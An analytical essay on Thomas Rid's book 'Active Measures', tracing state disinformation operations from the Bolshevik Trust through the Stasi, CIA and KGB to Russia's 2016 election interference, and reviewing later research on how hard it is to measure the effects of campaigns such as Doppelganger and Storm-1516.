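# Thomas Rid's "Active Measures" and what it teaches about AI-generated disinformation

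## What is an active measure, and what does the book say happened between the 1920s and 2016?

By the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence services widely used the term "active measures" for covert or half-covert operations that rely on some deception to weaken a foreign adversary. In the 1950s, the CIA called roughly the same work "political warfare", and most people today would call it disinformation or an influence operation. In *Active Measures* (2020), Thomas Rid follows the practice from the Bolshevik secret police of the 1920s to Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election.

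Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, came to the subject from computer security. He was tracing an old Russian hacking campaign when the 2016 leaks began. He published two investigations of the leaks that year and realized he knew a lot about digital espionage but little about disinformation. In March 2017, two days before he testified on the 2016 interference to the Senate intelligence committee, he spent an afternoon with Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak disinformation officer who had defected in 1968. He writes that Bittman taught him more than any technical report had.

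### What counts as an active measure

Rid's definition has three parts. An active measure is the methodical output of a large bureaucracy, usually an intelligence agency, so a politician's spontaneous lie does not count. It contains an element of disinformation. It also has a goal, normally to weaken an adversary. The goal may be as broad as setting allies against each other or as narrow as stopping one weapon or bringing about one political decision.

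An active measure must involve disinformation, but its content can be true. Forged documents qualify, but so do genuine documents from a disguised source, or true stories that an agent spreads while posing as someone else. In 1960, for example, the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, produced a pamphlet about lynchings and other racial violence in the United States, which was published in English and French in more than a dozen African countries. The pamphlet described real crimes, but the KGB attributed it to an African American activist group that did not exist.

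So disinformation need not be false, and Rid thinks people are also wrong to picture it as sophisticated and public. Operators in East and West found that airtight secrecy takes too much effort and brings little benefit, since late or partial exposure can even help the attacker. They were pragmatists, and much of their work was shoddy on purpose, or at least without regret. Some of their most successful operations never reached a newspaper. The KGB called these "silent" measures, and the best example in the book took place in the West German parliament.

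In April 1972 West Germany's conservative opposition tried to bring down Chancellor Willy Brandt with a vote of no confidence. The East German government wanted Brandt to stay, because his policy of détente suited the Soviet bloc politically and economically. Department X, the disinformation unit in the foreign intelligence arm of the Stasi (the Ministry of State Security), counted the likely votes and concluded it needed two conservatives to defect. It paid two of them 50,000 marks each. On 27 April the motion received 247 votes, two short of what it needed, and Brandt remained chancellor.

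The two men were deceived to different degrees. Julius Steiner visited East Berlin around a dozen times to meet his handlers. Leo Wagner, the executive officer of the conservatives in parliament, believed that he was helping American business circles interested in Eastern trade. A Bavarian journalist in the Stasi's pay had recruited him with this story and had flown to the United States to telephone him from there. Horst Kopp, the officer in charge, told Rid that he wrote four drafts of the story. When Steiner admitted in 1973 that he had taken money to abstain, which he claimed came from Brandt's own party, Wagner stood up in parliament to demand an investigation.

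Markus Wolf, who had run the Stasi's foreign intelligence, confirmed the payment to Steiner in 1997, and German federal prosecutors disclosed in 2000 that the Stasi had also paid Wagner. Rid relies on Kopp and surviving Stasi records for the details of the American pretence. Former officers have reasons to embellish their best operation, but the prosecutors' findings and Steiner's confession make the core of the story hard to doubt. The case is also unusual because the operation's effect can be measured in two votes.

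### Four waves

Rid divides the century into four waves, about a generation apart. The periods are rather loose (the 1972 vote falls between two of them), but they reflect real changes in who ran the operations and what resources they had.

**The 1920s and 1930s.** The operation that did most to shape what followed was code-named the Trust. After the Russian civil war, more than a million opponents of the Bolsheviks had fled abroad, many of them monarchists who hoped to return by force. In November 1921 the Cheka, the Bolshevik secret police under Feliks Dzerzhinsky, intercepted a letter in which émigrés praised Alexander Yakushev, a Moscow official who had told them that the next Russian government must come from people inside Russia. The Cheka arrested Yakushev, interrogated him for weeks, and then offered him the leadership of a fake monarchist underground with 400 nonexistent members.

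Yakushev travelled to Berlin and Paris on the Cheka's behalf to convince the émigrés that Bolshevism was rotting from within and that foreign intervention or terrorism would only rally Russians around the government, so the best course was to wait. The Trust also passed doctored military papers to the Estonian, Polish and Finnish intelligence services, which shared them with larger allies. There was so much of this material that in January 1923 the secret police set up a special office for *dezinformatsiya*, the first of its kind. In 1925 they staged a secret tour of Russia for Vasily Shulgin, a well-known émigré writer. He then sent the manuscript of his travel book to his "monarchist" friends in Moscow for a security check, and Dzerzhinsky's officers read and approved it. The scheme collapsed in 1927, when its finance officer fled to Finland and revealed it.

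Rid's account of the Trust relies mainly on a CIA study completed in 1967 and the Russian foreign intelligence service's official history of 1997. They agree on many details, but not on whether the Cheka invented the monarchist group or took over an existing one. The Russian history also credits the Trust with deterring a foreign invasion. That claim deserves less weight than the account of how the operation worked, because the agency is praising its own predecessors.

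**The 1950s.** After the Second World War, the Americans led in active measures. In West Berlin, the CIA funded the Kampfgruppe gegen Unmenschlichkeit (KgU, "Combat Group against Inhumanity"), a German anti-communist organisation that gave public lectures, floated leaflets over the border by balloon, and forged letters on a large scale. In 1954 alone, it carried out 157 operations of what the CIA called "administrative harassment". In one, it sent state shops in a Saxon town orders, apparently from East Berlin, to slash the prices of subsidised goods. The shops sold out before anyone discovered the forgery. In another, it wrote to foreign companies in the name of the East German trade ministry, saying that East Germany could accept no orders for several years. When the real ministry mailed corrections, the group's collaborators intercepted some and replaced them with new forgeries.

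A sister project, code-named LCCASSOCK, operated as an advertising firm under a former U-boat commander. By early 1954 it had counterfeited about thirty issues of official East German magazines, printing at least 20,000 copies of each. It later published horoscopes that predicted doom for Stasi officials, as well as an arguably good jazz magazine, which belonged to the CIA.

The CIA's link to the KgU was poorly hidden. A case officer handed bags of cash directly to the head of the group, and German newspapers repeatedly accused it of working for American intelligence. In a 1957 risk assessment, the CIA counted this as an advantage, because so many accusations were already in print that full exposure could do little further harm. The risk fell on KgU sympathisers, some of whom East German courts sentenced to long prison terms or, in a few cases, death. The CIA closed the KgU in 1960 and formally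 ended LCCASSOCK in May 1961, a few months before the Berlin Wall went up.

**The late 1970s and 1980s.** By this time the KGB had made active measures a bureaucratic routine. It has never opened its archives, so Rid works from those of its allies. His best source is almost thirty pages of notes that the head of Bulgaria's disinformation unit took in Moscow in 1979. They record briefings by Vladimir Ivanov, who led Service A, the KGB's disinformation department. Ivanov described annual plans with deadlines and named officers, a punch card for every proposed operation, and a computer called Active-1 that kept track of them all. He also complained that other parts of the KGB had begun wanting to run their own active measures.

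One success Ivanov cited was the forged memoir of Carlos Prats, a Chilean general and former defence minister assassinated in exile. Two Service A officers spent more than a year writing it, but their draft was clumsy and made Prats too much of a communist, so the KGB brought in Eduardo Labarca, an exiled Chilean journalist at Radio Moscow, to improve it. Such an operation needed signatures from Ivanov, the regional chief, a deputy head of the responsible directorate and the head of foreign intelligence. The book appeared in Mexico in 1977, and *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* published an article about it without suspecting the forgery. Labarca told Rid four decades later that he had known perfectly well whom he was working for.

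Other campaigns were far larger. When the United States tested the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation, the Soviet Union campaigned against it across Western Europe through its press, its front organisations and friendly communist parties. It also used a forged NATO letter. In March 1978 more than 40,000 people marched in Amsterdam, and in April news broke that President Carter had postponed production. Most of the protesters sincerely opposed the weapon, so it is unclear how much Moscow contributed to the outcome.

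In 2016, the Russian operation against the US election had two parts. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, stole and leaked private files. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a "troll farm" in St Petersburg, posted on social media posing as Americans.

On 19 March 2016, GRU officers sent fake Google security warnings to more than seventy people, including John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. Podesta's staff asked the campaign's help desk, which told them to change the password and gave them a safe link, but they clicked the forged one. Two days later, the GRU had more than 50,000 of his emails. In April, it broke into the networks of the Democratic Party's congressional campaign committee, and from there into those of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the party.

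The GRU officers were less skilled at publishing the files than at stealing them. In early June they opened a website, DCLeaks, which they attributed to "American hacktivists", but almost nobody noticed it. On 14 June *The Washington Post* and the security firm CrowdStrike blamed Russian government hackers for the DNC break-in. The next day the GRU hurriedly invented "Guccifer 2.0", a supposed lone hacker who claimed credit for it. Its officers stamped several files "confidential" to make them more enticing. They also left the user name "Feliks Edmundovich", written in Cyrillic, in the documents' metadata, a reference to Dzerzhinsky, who ran the Trust.

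They reached a mass audience only through WikiLeaks, the online publisher of leaked documents, which released nearly 20,000 DNC emails on 22 July, three days before the Democratic convention. The emails showed party officials, who were supposed to be neutral, siding with Clinton against Bernie Sanders, and the party's chair resigned within days. From 7 October until the election, WikiLeaks published Podesta's inbox in daily instalments. Apart from the doctored markings, the leaked documents were genuine. The deception was about who was leaking them and why, which is enough to meet Rid's definition of an active measure.

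The IRA fits that definition less well. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government contracts, funded it through shell companies, spending about $1.25 million a month by September 2016. Its employees worked twelve-hour shifts with quotas for comments. They ran accounts such as "Pamela Moore", a supposed conservative Texan, and "Tennessee GOP", which posed as the state's Republicans, as well as others posing as black activists. Rid found no sign that they coordinated with the GRU or knew of its leaks in advance. He describes the arrangement as a new division of labour, in which the intelligence services still do the stealing and leaking while a contractor does the cheap, noisy work. He also considers the IRA the least effective part of the whole effort.

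### The three arguments

Rid draws a conceptual, a historical and a technological argument from these events. The conceptual argument is that large disinformation campaigns attack what he calls the liberal epistemic order, a political system that trusts certain institutions (courts, science, the press, public administration) to establish facts. He thinks a democracy that builds a bureaucracy for lying will also damage its own institutions.

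Rid argues that the internet made active measures "more active and less measured". They became cheaper, quicker and easier to deny, and the culture of anonymous activism around WikiLeaks gave spies an excellent disguise. But the operations also became harder to steer and assess. The GRU's dealings with WikiLeaks illustrate this loss of control. When a reporter asked Guccifer 2.0 in August 2016 why it did not hand its files to WikiLeaks, the officer behind the account replied that he did not know when or if WikiLeaks would publish them.

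The historical argument is the most contentious of the three. Rid argues that East and West were morally and operationally equivalent in their use of active measures for only one decade after the Second World War. When the Berlin Wall went up, he writes, "the West deescalated as the East escalated."

### Did the West stop?

The dates have to be read loosely, since the CIA's Berlin fronts peaked in 1957, twelve years after the war. If the decade is roughly the 1950s, the claim about American operations in Germany looks sound, because Rid documents the rise and closure of those fronts. He also gives figures for the Soviet side. Bittman put the number of individual disinformation operations in the Cold War at more than ten thousand, and Sergei Kondrashev, who briefly headed Service A in 1968, remembered reviewing three or four new proposals a day.

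But Berlin is only part of the West, and the historian Rory Cormac observed in *Don't Mention the Russians*, a friendly review from July 2020, that the book deals mainly with the two Germanies and the United States. Britain is the obvious gap, and Cormac's research has since filled much of it. In early 2019, the British government declassified files from the Information Research Department, the Foreign Office's secret propaganda unit. Cormac's *Techniques of Covert Propaganda* transcribes one of them, a briefing note with a list of British forgery operations. The note dates from the mid-1960s, several years after the West had supposedly stood down. His later book *Fakers* draws on thousands of these files. The host of SpyCast (2026), the podcast of the International Spy Museum in Washington, introduced it as a story of forgeries and impersonations across Europe, Africa and the Caribbean,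 meant to smear critics and stir up tension among Britain's foes.

The British files contradict the picture of a general Western retreat, but they don't establish that the two sides were equals, because a list of forgeries in a briefing note shows far less activity than three or four proposals a day. Other reviewers disagree about whether the book is fair. Tom Raeburn called its treatment balanced in a review for a Royal Air Force journal, also titled *Active Measures*, while Colin Challen complained in the magazine Lobster that Rid generally writes from a Western perspective.

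The more awkward case began in the spring of 2020, the year the book came out. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors, analysts and researchers, and on an internal document from X, formerly Twitter. The US military, working from a psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida, used fake accounts to turn people in developing countries against Chinese medical aid. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," a senior officer told Reuters. Reporters identified at least 300 accounts that matched insiders' descriptions of the Philippine operation. These accounts posed as Filipinos and disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, which would be the first available there. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the campaign claimed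 that the vaccine contained pork gelatin and that Islam might therefore forbid it. The manufacturer denied using any pig products.

This meets every part of Rid's definition: a large bureaucracy, false identities, and the aim of weakening a rival's influence. According to Reuters, the Pentagon had already set up front news outlets and paid local figures to sway opinion abroad after the September 2001 attacks, and had used fake social media accounts since about 2010. Nobody knows whether the anti-vaccine campaign caused deaths. Filipinos were very slow to accept vaccination in 2021, but many had distrusted vaccines since a troubled dengue vaccination programme in 2016, and the reporters could not determine how many people saw the posts.

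Several facts support Rid's side. At least six senior State Department officials objected to the plan. Facebook's executives complained to the military in 2020 and then to the new administration, and in the spring of 2021 the White House ordered the military to stop. After journalists exposed the affair, the Philippine Senate opened a hearing, and the Pentagon admitted to Manila that it had made "some missteps", as The Express Tribune reported. It is hard to imagine the KGB answering to anyone in this way. Rid also warns that weakened democracies give in more easily to the temptation to use active measures, and that the habit will corrode them from within. He could therefore reasonably count the vaccine campaign as support for his conceptual argument, even though it damages his historical one.

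The safeguards were slow, however. A secret 2019 order had allowed commanders to bypass the diplomats, the posts went on for about a year, and some continued after the White House had forbidden them. The Pentagon has since restored a role for ambassadors and restricted messages aimed at whole populations, but it has not stopped clandestine influence work. Reuters found that General Dynamics IT, the contractor whose careless work had made the fake accounts easy to trace, won a $493 million contract in February 2024 to continue providing such services.

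The historical argument holds up only as a narrower claim, that from about 1961 until the end of the Cold War the Soviet bloc ran far more of these operations than the CIA did in Europe and built far larger institutions to run them. Extending that claim to "the West" as a whole, or to the years since 2001, is too generous.

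## Why are the effects of disinformation so hard to measure?

Very few active measures have results as easy to count as the two votes the Stasi bought in 1972. Most aim to make a country more divided or less willing to support an ally, while many other things push opinion in the same direction. Rid argues that disinformation is inherently hard to measure, and that the internet made the problem worse despite all the data it generates.

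### Rid's reasoning

The effects of disinformation are hard to measure partly because operators usually look for an existing grievance to amplify rather than create one. At the SDA, the Moscow contractor behind the fake news sites of the Doppelganger campaign, 20 to 25 of the roughly 100 staff only monitored the press, Telegram groups and social media in the target countries. One winter the SDA tried to blame Ukrainian refugees for the cost of heating in Germany. An angry post about heating bills might then come from a troll, someone who had read a troll's post, or someone with a large heating bill, and all three would look the same. In an interview published as *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), Rid called this the conundrum of the SDA's files: once an operation has amplified an organic theme, it is very hard to say which part of the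 debate is real.

To isolate the operators' contribution, a researcher would have to know what the debate would have looked like without them. Some people thought they were seeing this in October 2026, when viral posts claimed that Ukrainian strikes on the data centres of Yandex, the Russian internet company, had silenced the bots behind online support for Germany's AfD, Reform UK and the American MAGA movement. The network analysis firm Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, also found that the evidence did not support the story, and warned that researchers' shrinking access to platform data makes such claims harder to check.

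The people who know an operation best also have reasons to exaggerate its success. Intelligence agencies compete for budgets, so they want numbers that prove their worth. In the early 1970s, Bittman warned that the desire for quick and visible success sometimes makes a service "the victim of its own propaganda and disinformation". Rid says some Cold War officers later admitted they had overstated how clearly they could show results, because doing so brought them money and promotions. The incentive exists on the other side too. Rid joked to Jurecic that people in Moscow, Brussels and Washington make money by exaggerating the effects of disinformation, and may well make the most in Washington.

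Digital platforms count every view, like and share, but these counts are unreliable measures of a campaign's effect because an operator can fake them as easily as the posts themselves. In *What Is Disinformation?*, the introduction to *Active Measures*, Rid compares bots to the laugh track of a television show. An agency that uses bots to boost its own posts and then reports the resulting figures to its superiors has not measured the posts' effect on people, which is why he calls such figures "to a significant degree, themselves disinformation".

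Rid applies this to 2016 with a thought experiment. Suppose nobody had exposed the GRU or the IRA, and each had to prove its success to its bosses. The GRU could point to weeks of press coverage of Podesta's emails, which would not have existed without the leak, and to the Clinton campaign's reactions. The IRA could offer little except its engagement figures, which he finds unimpressive. The GRU has the better case because it put something new into the debate, whereas the IRA mostly added to arguments Americans were already having. But even the GRU could only prove that it had changed the news, and it is much harder to measure how many votes the coverage moved.

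### The IRA on Twitter

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is the best direct test of the IRA's effect. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans three times between April and October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The respondents had also shared their Twitter account details, so the researchers could collect the posts of every account the respondents followed, 1.2 billion in all, and search for posts from accounts that Twitter later attributed to the IRA.

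About fifteen people, 1% of the respondents, accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian posts, and 10% of respondents accounted for 98%. Self-described strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the IRA was mostly reaching people who already favoured Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the median feed contained no Russian posts, and the average feed contained about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

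The researchers then checked whether people with more exposure changed their views more between the first survey and the last. They looked at eight issues, such as the border wall, and at general ideology, how far apart people thought the candidates were, and the vote. They found no meaningful relationship. For 17 of the 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Their central estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain.

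Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each, and the top of that range, taken alone, does not quite rule out an effect of that size among Twitter users. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, and the posts went mainly to committed Republicans, so it seems very unlikely that the IRA's tweets decided the election.

The study has other limits, most of which Eady and colleagues point out. They could see which posts appeared in a feed, but not which ones people read. Exposure wasn't randomly assigned, so the results show an association rather than a cause. The study also covers only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years, and it doesn't cover the GRU's leaks. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked,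 which made them doubt their elections. Rid similarly writes in the book that the 2016 operation was "designed to be overestimated". That intention is hard to prove, but a survey that compares exposed with unexposed Twitter users would miss this kind of damage, since both groups watched the same news about Russian interference.

### What the SDA could prove to the Kremlin

If Rid is right, operators should struggle to tell whether their own work succeeds. In August 2024 an anonymous source gave the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the news site Delfi Estonia about 3,000 internal SDA documents, totaling 2.4 gigabytes. This was the first of two leaks from the agency. Rid studied the documents for his *Foreign Affairs* article *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*.

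The SDA set precise targets, such as a ten-point fall in President Biden's approval rating. But Biden's approval also depended on inflation, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and what voters thought of his age. Even if it had fallen by ten points, the SDA could not have known how much of the fall it had caused.

The figures more closely tied to the SDA's work were small. Between November 2023 and August 2024, some 700 of the campaign's sites drew about 800,000 views, an average of about 1,140 per site, or roughly four a day. Some sites presumably did much better than others, and some of the visitors were probably researchers or bots. A change of method partly explains the small numbers. Cold War officers tried to trick real journalists, because a forgery that got into CBS or *Der Spiegel* reached a huge audience. The SDA instead copied journalists' names and the look of their websites, and then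 had to find its own audience.

So the agency counted other things. According to a report by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, republished by FinChannel, the agency boasted in a video of producing 39,899 pieces of content between January and April 2024. An internal document also listed nearly 34 million comments from its bot network over the same four months. These figures measure output, and would be the same if nobody had read any of it. The agency also kept a spreadsheet of 163 press reports about its own work. Rid noticed that some of the agency's reports boasted about this coverage before giving any figures on what it had done. The first sentence of a promotional video made for the presidential administration mentions "Doppelganger", a name that came from the people who exposed the agency.

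*Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) describes an internal analysis in which the SDA took Meta's figure of more than 40 million misleading posts detected in Europe in the first half of 2023 and tried to estimate how many were its own. Having no data on this, it picked one fact-checking organisation each in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and calculated what share of their posts dealt with SDA material. It concluded that the campaign was succeeding in France and Germany, and recommended expanding the work to Italy and Spain. The agency was treating debunkings of its stories as evidence of success and using them to argue for more business.

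In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a Lund University study of the leaked files, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) conclude, much as Rid does, that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact. Rid still counts the press attention as a real effect, and a large one for the SDA, an office of a hundred people.

### Was the reach larger than the website figures suggest?

The page views leave out much of the campaign's audience, because the SDA also bought advertisements on Facebook. Bouchaud and colleagues found 480 screenshots of its advertising accounts in the leak. The ads in these screenshots appeared at least 15.2 million times and drew at least 74,000 clicks between May and July 2022 alone. For later ads, Meta's public archive shows how many accounts each one reached but not how many people clicked, so Bouchaud and colleagues applied the average click rate from 2022, 0.57%, and estimated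 about 192,000 clicks between August 2023 and October 2024. The report's summary gives "over 123,000", so it is safer to treat the two figures as a rough range.

The true total is probably higher, since the researchers counted only ads they had detected in four European countries. However, the click rate varied a lot from ad to ad and may have changed after 2022. About 994 out of every 1,000 people who saw an ad did not click on it, but some ads carried their whole message in a cartoon, so people could take it in without clicking. All this suggests that the SDA reached many more people than its websites did, but it doesn't measure how the ads affected anyone's opinion.

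On 2 October 2023, Elon Musk posted a meme of a man with a strained face, edited to show Zelensky, with a caption joking about his requests for aid. RFE/RL reported that users reshared the meme 86,000 times and that the SDA claimed in its records to have created it. The Insider's *Poster boy* cites minutes of a meeting at the Russian presidential administration three days after the post, which contain the note "Musk's meme — made by Sofia". Sofia Zakharova was the official who supervised the contractor. If the claim is true, this one post probably reached more people than all 700 websites.

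Rid generally thinks such claims prove very little. He told Jurecic that the SDA's internal record-keeping was so shallow and unprofessional that he could not accept the agency's claim of credit as proof that it had done something. The SDA also claims in its documents that other prominent Americans, including Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, amplified its material, but it offers no good evidence. The Musk case gives good reason for Rid's caution. The records are not clearly consistent about whether the contractor or the official made the meme, and both had reason to want the credit. The Insider also reports that when the propagandists failed to get another repost from Musk, they faked one.

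### Eleven invented stories

Researchers can measure the effects much better when an operation invents its story from nothing. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that places fabricated stories online and pays influencers to spread them until ordinary users repeat them without knowing the source. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the campaign released eleven stories about luxuries that Zelensky or his wife had supposedly bought, including yachts, a French vineyard, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery.

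Such stories are easy to trace. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelensky before, and it is difficult to discuss the story without using the word. The researchers counted all posts on X that named Zelensky or his wife, and calculated what share of them also contained a story's keywords, from four weeks before its release to four weeks after. They then estimated this equation:

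share of story *i* in week *t* = *a*ᵢ + *B*₀·Week0 + *B*₁·Week1 + … + *B*₄·Week4 + error

Here *a*ᵢ is the story's normal level in the four weeks before release, and each *B* is the average rise above that level in a given week. They did the same for Google searches worldwide. They also had a language model sort a random sample of 40,000 posts about Zelensky into those that implied he was corrupt, those that debunked the idea, and the rest. The table shows the normal level, then the change from it in percentage points.

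| | X posts with the story's keywords | X posts implying corruption | Google searches with the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6* | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6* | −0.6* | +0.8 |
| Three weeks later | +0.3* | +2.0* | +0.4* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In the week after a new story's release, an average of about 8% of posts about Zelensky concerned that story. X carried about 75,000 posts about him on an average day, so 8% would be around 40,000 posts in a typical week. Linvill said in an interview that any marketing company would celebrate such a share (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*).

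The corruption column matters because people using the keywords might have been mocking the stories, or the new accusations might have replaced older ones. But overall talk of corruption rose from about 10% to 17% of posts, and debunkings made up only 0.3% of the sample. The effect faded within a week each time. Over the whole 18 months, the eleven stories made accusations of corruption about a tenth more common than they would otherwise have been.

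These numbers may overstate the campaign's effect. The 8% includes the influencers' paid posts, and fake accounts may have added more, although the result held when the researchers removed the accounts with the fewest followers. The method also assumes that nothing else drove the spikes, such as a news event that Storm-1516 had waited for. The eleven stories were only 17% of the campaign's known output. Warren and colleagues estimate that the whole campaign could have influenced 7 to 10% of the discussion on its chosen topics, but this assumes that its other stories did as well as the Bugatti story. The Google results are the most reassuring evidence, because they suggest that real people were curious enough to look the stories up.

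The study shows that Rid's first step is too general. In the 2024 interview, he named Zelensky's corruption and the yachts as themes that Russians had amplified but did not seem to have originated. Warren and colleagues trace the yacht story to Storm-1516, and they could separate it from the organic debate even though it looked organic. Rid's point still holds for the broader accusation that Zelensky is corrupt. One post in ten already implied this before each release, and nobody can say how many of those posts were influenced by earlier Russian work.

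### Why beliefs and votes are harder

Posts and searches leave a dated public record, and an invented story starts with almost none, so even a brief rise stands out. Beliefs leave no such record, so researchers have to ask the same people repeatedly, and the answers shift for many reasons. Support for Ukraine fell among Republican-leaning Americans in these years and not among Democrats, but prominent Republicans were arguing against aid at the same time. Effects on votes are even harder to measure, because votes are secret and each election happens only once.

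The effects are also likely to be small. Eady and colleagues cite a large American field experiment in which professional, well-targeted political advertisements moved opinions by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Their own study could only rule out effects about twenty times that size or larger, so the IRA could have been as persuasive as a professional campaign without the study detecting it. The effects of other media are also hard to measure. Wilde (2024), who has written with Rid, notes that scholars have argued for a century about how much any media change people's minds.

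Warren and colleagues raise another problem with studies like Eady's, which compare people who received a campaign's messages with people who did not. Someone who never saw the original yacht story but heard it from a friend, in the friend's own words, counts as unexposed. If that happens often, the two groups become more alike and the comparison understates the effect. The objection is fair, but it only shows that such studies could miss something and gives no reason to think they missed much.

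Warren and colleagues also argue that a campaign can change policy without changing any beliefs. Earlier research on Twitter found that legislators tend to follow the topics their supporters discuss, so a politician might mistake a week of heavy posting for a shift in opinion. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Their example is Greene, who linked to the yacht story and called the funding of Ukraine a corrupt scheme. She had opposed that funding long before the story appeared, so it may have given her a new argument without changing any votes.

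## How does disinformation blur fact and forgery, and does exposing it help?

Rid thinks a disinformation campaign can do slow damage by making people less able, or less willing, to tell fact from forgery, even when nobody can show that it changed a single vote. In the closing chapter of *Active Measures*, he accepts that the line between the two may be clear when an officer inserts a fake paragraph into a genuine document. The line fades later because people's reactions to the forgery are real. For example, a bogus invitation can bring genuine protesters into the street.

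### A forged page in a real war plan

Rid's introduction uses the KGB's 1960 pamphlet on lynchings as an example of "entirely accurate information", but his chapter on the pamphlet describes it as mostly accurate. It quoted sources such as the Associated Press, but it also claimed, falsely, that the Ku Klux Klan was forming units of killers to send to the Congo. Around the same time, Soviet bloc officers were also fabricating examples of the American racism they denounced. African and Asian delegates at the United Nations received racist threats signed in the Klan's name, which the CIA traced to East Germany. Rid thinks Moscow probably had the idea.

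The KGB could also hide one lie among genuine papers. In the early 1960s Robert Lee Johnson, an American sergeant spying for the KGB, repeatedly broke into a vault at Orly airfield near Paris and photographed top-secret documents. By 1969 the war plans among them were obsolete, so the KGB's Service A used them as propaganda. It added a forged page of corrections, most of them trivial. One changed "Berlin Command" to "US Army, Berlin", but another authorised the use of nuclear weapons of up to ten kilotons in friendly and neutral countries if "military necessity" required it.

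Horst Wendland, the deputy head of West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had shot himself in October 1968. The KGB wrote a cover letter for the package from an invented friend of Wendland's, who said that Wendland had given him the papers and hinted that their contents had driven Wendland to suicide. Magazines in Italy, Britain and West Germany received copies.

Two British peace magazines considered whether the plan was a forgery and decided to publish it anyway. *Peace News* thought the question made little difference, because the Americans probably had a very similar plan. *Sanity*, the magazine of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, reasoned that forgers must have thought the plan close enough to the truth for people to believe it. The editors understood the difference between a real document and a fake one but had stopped caring about it, which is the clearest example in the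 book of what Rid fears. But they were already campaigning against nuclear weapons, so the KGB may have found this attitude rather than created it.

### How activists kept forgeries alive

The US Army had a real counterinsurgency manual, Field Manual 30-31, with a classified Supplement A. In the 1970s the KGB forged a Supplement B in nearly flawless army prose. Under its instructions, American intelligence officers were to infiltrate left-wing insurgent groups in allied countries. If the host government seemed too relaxed about communism, the officers were to use those groups for attacks that would frighten it into action. Anyone who believed the forgery could see left-wing terrorism as an American plot.

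A Turkish magazine published the forgery in 1975, and the story soon died down. It revived in 1978, after the Red Brigades, an Italian far-left group, kidnapped and murdered the politician Aldo Moro. A Spanish weekly printed the forged supplement, and the Italian weekly *L'Europeo* followed. The US embassy in Rome said the supplement was a fake, but wrongly added that the manual had never had one.

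In January 1979 the *Covert Action Information Bulletin*, a small Washington magazine hostile to the CIA, published the full English text. William Schaap, one of its editors, knew about the embassy's denial and used it as evidence that the document was real. He argued that the Americans had kept quiet when it appeared in Turkey and Spain, and had made a false statement when they finally spoke. The editors had got the text from a man who said he worked for the army. One of them, Louis Wolf, later said they had been afraid to ask the man too many questions in case they lost the document.

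Activists blamed the US government for AIDS before the KGB did. Charley Shively, who edited a gay periodical in Boston, suggested in the early 1980s that the government had funded the disease. The KGB followed in July 1983 with an anonymous letter in *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper. Hardly anyone noticed the letter, which Rid estimates was about 80% fact. It drew on official documents about real, secret Pentagon and CIA experiments.

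The KGB tried again in 1985, when fear of AIDS had spread much further. Jakob Segal, a retired East Berlin biologist, became the story's main advocate, and in March 1987 *CBS Evening News* reported the Soviet claim to about 15 million viewers, adding that it came with no hard evidence. That October, days after the US secretary of state complained to Mikhail Gorbachev, the main Soviet government newspaper printed a disavowal by two scientists. Segal kept promoting the theory until he died in 1995. Ten years later Kanye West rapped that the government administered AIDS. Rid doesn't blame the KGB for the lyric, because the rumour also had American roots and nobody can now separate the two sources.

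### How does Rid know that trust is melting?

Rid fits these cases into a larger argument about the liberal epistemic order, which he sets out in *What Is Disinformation?* and develops in the last chapter. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A liberal democracy depends on the institutions it trusts to establish facts, among which Rid includes intelligence agencies under democratic control. After a close election, for instance, the losers have to trust the count.
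2. These institutions can settle disputes only while people value evidence above feeling and loyalty to their own side.
3. Large disinformation campaigns weaken that preference. As it gets harder to tell facts from lies, it gets easier to tell friends from enemies.
4. Such campaigns therefore damage democracy itself, even if each individual lie achieves little.

Rid thinks disinformation also damages the country that spreads it. An agency that deceives people on a large scale for many years will shape its whole culture around deception, and citizens will have less reason to trust their own public administration. He concludes that no country can excel at both disinformation and democracy.

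This last claim fits awkwardly with his own history. He considers the CIA of the 1950s at least as good at political warfare as the Soviets, and the United States was a democracy. Rid could reply that he means deception over a long period, and that the CIA closed its Berlin fronts after about a decade. That would save the claim, but the book would then have no example of a democracy that practiced deception long enough to test it. The AIDS story offers him some indirect support, because American agencies had run secret experiments on their own citizens, which made later denials less believable. But disinformation caused only part of that damage, and the rest came from secrecy and abuse.

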